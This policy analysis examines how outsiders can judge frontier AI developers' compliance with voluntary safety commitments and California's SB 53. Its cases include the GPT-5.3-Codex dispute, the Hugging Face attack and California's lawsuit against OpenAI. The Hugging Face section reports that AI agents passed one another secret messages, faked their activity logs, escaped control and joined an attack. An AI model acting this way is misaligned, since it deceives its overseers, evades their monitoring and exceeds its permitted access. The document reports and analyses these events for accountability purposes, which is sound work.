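Outsiders know far more about what frontier developers have published than about what they have done. Researchers have scored companies' public documents against their voluntary promises. Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, is in force, and much of the evidence about compliance with it is confidential. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a developer violated it.

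### Scores on the White House promises

The most detailed scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight voluntary commitments of 2023. Seven companies made them that July, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. It scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models' defences. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the question asked.

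| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% (25 of 30 points) |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% (4 of 30 points) |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

The last figure comes from three questions about protecting weights, on which the 16 companies could have earned a total of 48 points. They earned about eight. Eleven companies earned none, and the points all went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

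But a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent security that didn't disclose it would score the same as one with poor security. Some of the 16 companies also build few models of their own, so a promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. Apple also had only about five months between signing and the cut-off, while OpenAI had 17.

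The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. This is weak evidence of the Forum's influence, since its members are also the companies most likely to have staff who write this kind of document.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because OpenAI, for example, might have hired outside testers without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House's published deadlines for its 2026 accord don't include such a report.

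### Twelve policies from 20 companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published policies in December 2025, up from three when it first compared them in August 2024. At least eight of the 20 companies had therefore not published a policy.

METR compares what the policies contain but doesn't check whether companies follow them. Nine of the 12 policies included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for stopping development.

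Companies can also weaken a policy after publishing it. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading companies twice a year, warned that many of them were quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The institute is a campaign group, so it isn't neutral, but the 2025 study that scored companies' frameworks reported something similar.

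### A disputed release in February

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required safeguards for such a model against behaviour like deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the group is right, OpenAI broke the law as well as its promise.

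OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

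One dispute is about what the sentence in the framework means. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The other is about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

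OpenAI used the safety report it published with the model to explain how it interpreted its own rule. That was better than saying nothing, but customers and critics learned of the interpretation only when the rule first became an obstacle. OpenAI also had to publish a revised framework with a justification within 30 days if the explanation materially changed the framework, but not if it only clarified what the framework had always meant.

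SB 53 bans misleading statements, but legislators amended it to exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI could therefore have been wrong about its framework without breaking the ban. The exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework.

An Illinois-style audit would help here, because an auditor could read what OpenAI's staff wrote about the sentence before the release. If staff assumed in internal emails from 2025 that high cyber risk alone triggered the safeguards, the Midas Project would have a strong case, but outsiders can't tell whether they did. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has been made public.

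The dispute also affects whether OpenAI met the deadline for its paperwork. OpenAI didn't publish its separate compliance framework until 28 May, so in February it was presumably relying on the Preparedness Framework. If that document covered the ten topics in the statute, OpenAI met the deadline. Otherwise, it may have been in breach from January to May, which would matter more than one disputed release.

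### The attack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face attack in July was a much bigger test of the law. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

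At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. By the state's interpretation, OpenAI did not violate the law's reporting requirement.

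That reading is probably right for most of the definition, since nobody was hurt. It is doubtful for the clause on models that deceive their developers, which excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and doesn't seem to have been testing whether they would falsify their logs. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had spoken, so he may not have known about the logs. It is harder to say whether the deception showed enough added catastrophic risk to count, and the state hasn't publicly explained how it would decide.

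OpenAI seems to think SB 53 is too weak, since it asked California to strengthen the law in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, is a little unfair, because the bill OpenAI clearly opposed was the earlier SB 1047.

Committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." That is fair for the confidential summaries of internal risks and incident reports, and the state's first yearly digest of incidents isn't due until 2027. But it goes too far for the public duties, because anyone can look for a framework on a company's website or check whether a safety report came out on the day of a release.

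Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. In the most serious incident of the law's first year, the public evidence came from Hugging Face, which detected the attack, from OpenAI, which chose to publish an account, and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access.

Those investigators could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The investigators reported detailed findings about the models but couldn't determine whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

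### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

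The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. No court has tested these allegations.

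OpenAI told CNBC in a statement that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It argued that California was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicised far fewer incidents, and Reuters had to uncover one of them, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give details. Still, if the figure is right, an investigation with legal force obtained a number that neither voluntary disclosure nor SB 53's reporting rules had made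 public.

| Claim | Who makes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex | The Midas Project | OpenAI denies it; no public finding |
| The Hugging Face attack was too minor to report under SB 53 | The state's emergency office | An official's reading; no court has considered it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | California, citing OpenAI's own admission | Untested in court |
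| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | California | Untested in court |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | California | Untested; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53's rules against misleading the public about safety and breaking one's own policies apply only to statements about catastrophic risk and to the published framework, and the law has the good-faith exemption. The unfair competition law is broader, and it also covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

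The fines look tiny. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If a court counted every misled customer separately, the sum could be far larger. The state also wants an order stopping the practices, which would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money.

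### Did the legal duty change anything?

The simplest check, comparing what a company published before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, reveals little about the largest developers. The 12 policies that METR counted were all public before that date. A developer that already put the necessary information in its system cards also complied with the rules on transparency reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Every large developer could therefore have complied with those rules without changing what it published.

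Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new compliance frameworks, but the main change was in the legal status of their contents. OpenAI also wrote its framework for the EU's Code of Practice, so no one can tell how much of it exists because of California's law.

The duty to report risks from internal use to the state is more likely to have changed companies' behavior, because they did not regularly do this voluntarily before. Unfortunately, only officials can see the summaries that companies send.

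A stronger method would compare companies inside the law's scope with companies outside it. Suppose a researcher scored both groups' safety disclosures out of 100 and found this:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies the law covers | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Companies it doesn't cover | 40 | 52 | +12 |

In an invented example, companies covered by a law improve by 15 points, and companies not covered improve by 12. The better estimate of the law's effect is the 3-point difference, rather than the 15 points from a before-and-after comparison, because the uncovered companies improved without the law. The scores from Wang and colleagues could serve as part of a real baseline, since they stop at the end of 2024, before any of the state laws passed.

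Even this method would be hard to apply to 2026, because it assumes that, apart from the law, the same things happened to both groups, which wasn't true that year. The incidents listed in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) involved models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The law probably covers these large companies, and they would have been under pressure to disclose more after July even without it.

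Investors and large customers also put pressure on developers. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about serious risks. Large customers may ask for test results before they buy. Both pressures fall mostly on the same big developers as the law does, so a researcher could easily mistake their effect for the law's.

Because companies write their own frameworks, a rising compliance rate could mean that they behaved better or that they promised less. For example, a company might promise ten safety steps and take eight. The next year, it might delete three of the promises, including the two it broke, and take the remaining seven steps. Its compliance rate would rise from 80% to 100% even though it took one fewer safety step. Any study of the law's effects would need to score what companies promised as well as what they did.

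### Weaker promises and a shelved model

Anthropic's most important policy change since the law took effect weakened a promise. METR's December 2025 comparison listed Anthropic among the eight companies with policies on when they would halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but a company can make the same argument whenever stopping becomes expensive.

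The commitments were in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so dropping them carried no penalty under SB 53 unless the company's compliance framework repeated them. Anthropic gave up a promise about when it would stop, but the policy is now more specific about what the company will disclose and promises regular Risk Reports, with outside reviews in some cases.

The Next Web reported that signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in November, and that the organisers cited the February decision. Anthropic hasn't restored the commitments, although its chief executive has since called for laws that would require every frontier developer to slow down.

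OpenAI is the clearest case of a company holding back a model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and no regulator ordered the delay. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, in the same month that Bonta opened his investigation. The company was already rewriting its safety rules because of the attack, according to The Next Web. By then it was also legally bound to follow a framework in which it had promised not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk.

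In February, OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in a way that allowed it to release GPT-5.3-Codex, but in September it abandoned the planned launch of another model. The second model may simply have done worse in testing, but OpenAI also had much more to lose from another mistake after spending the summer explaining an attack by its own agents.
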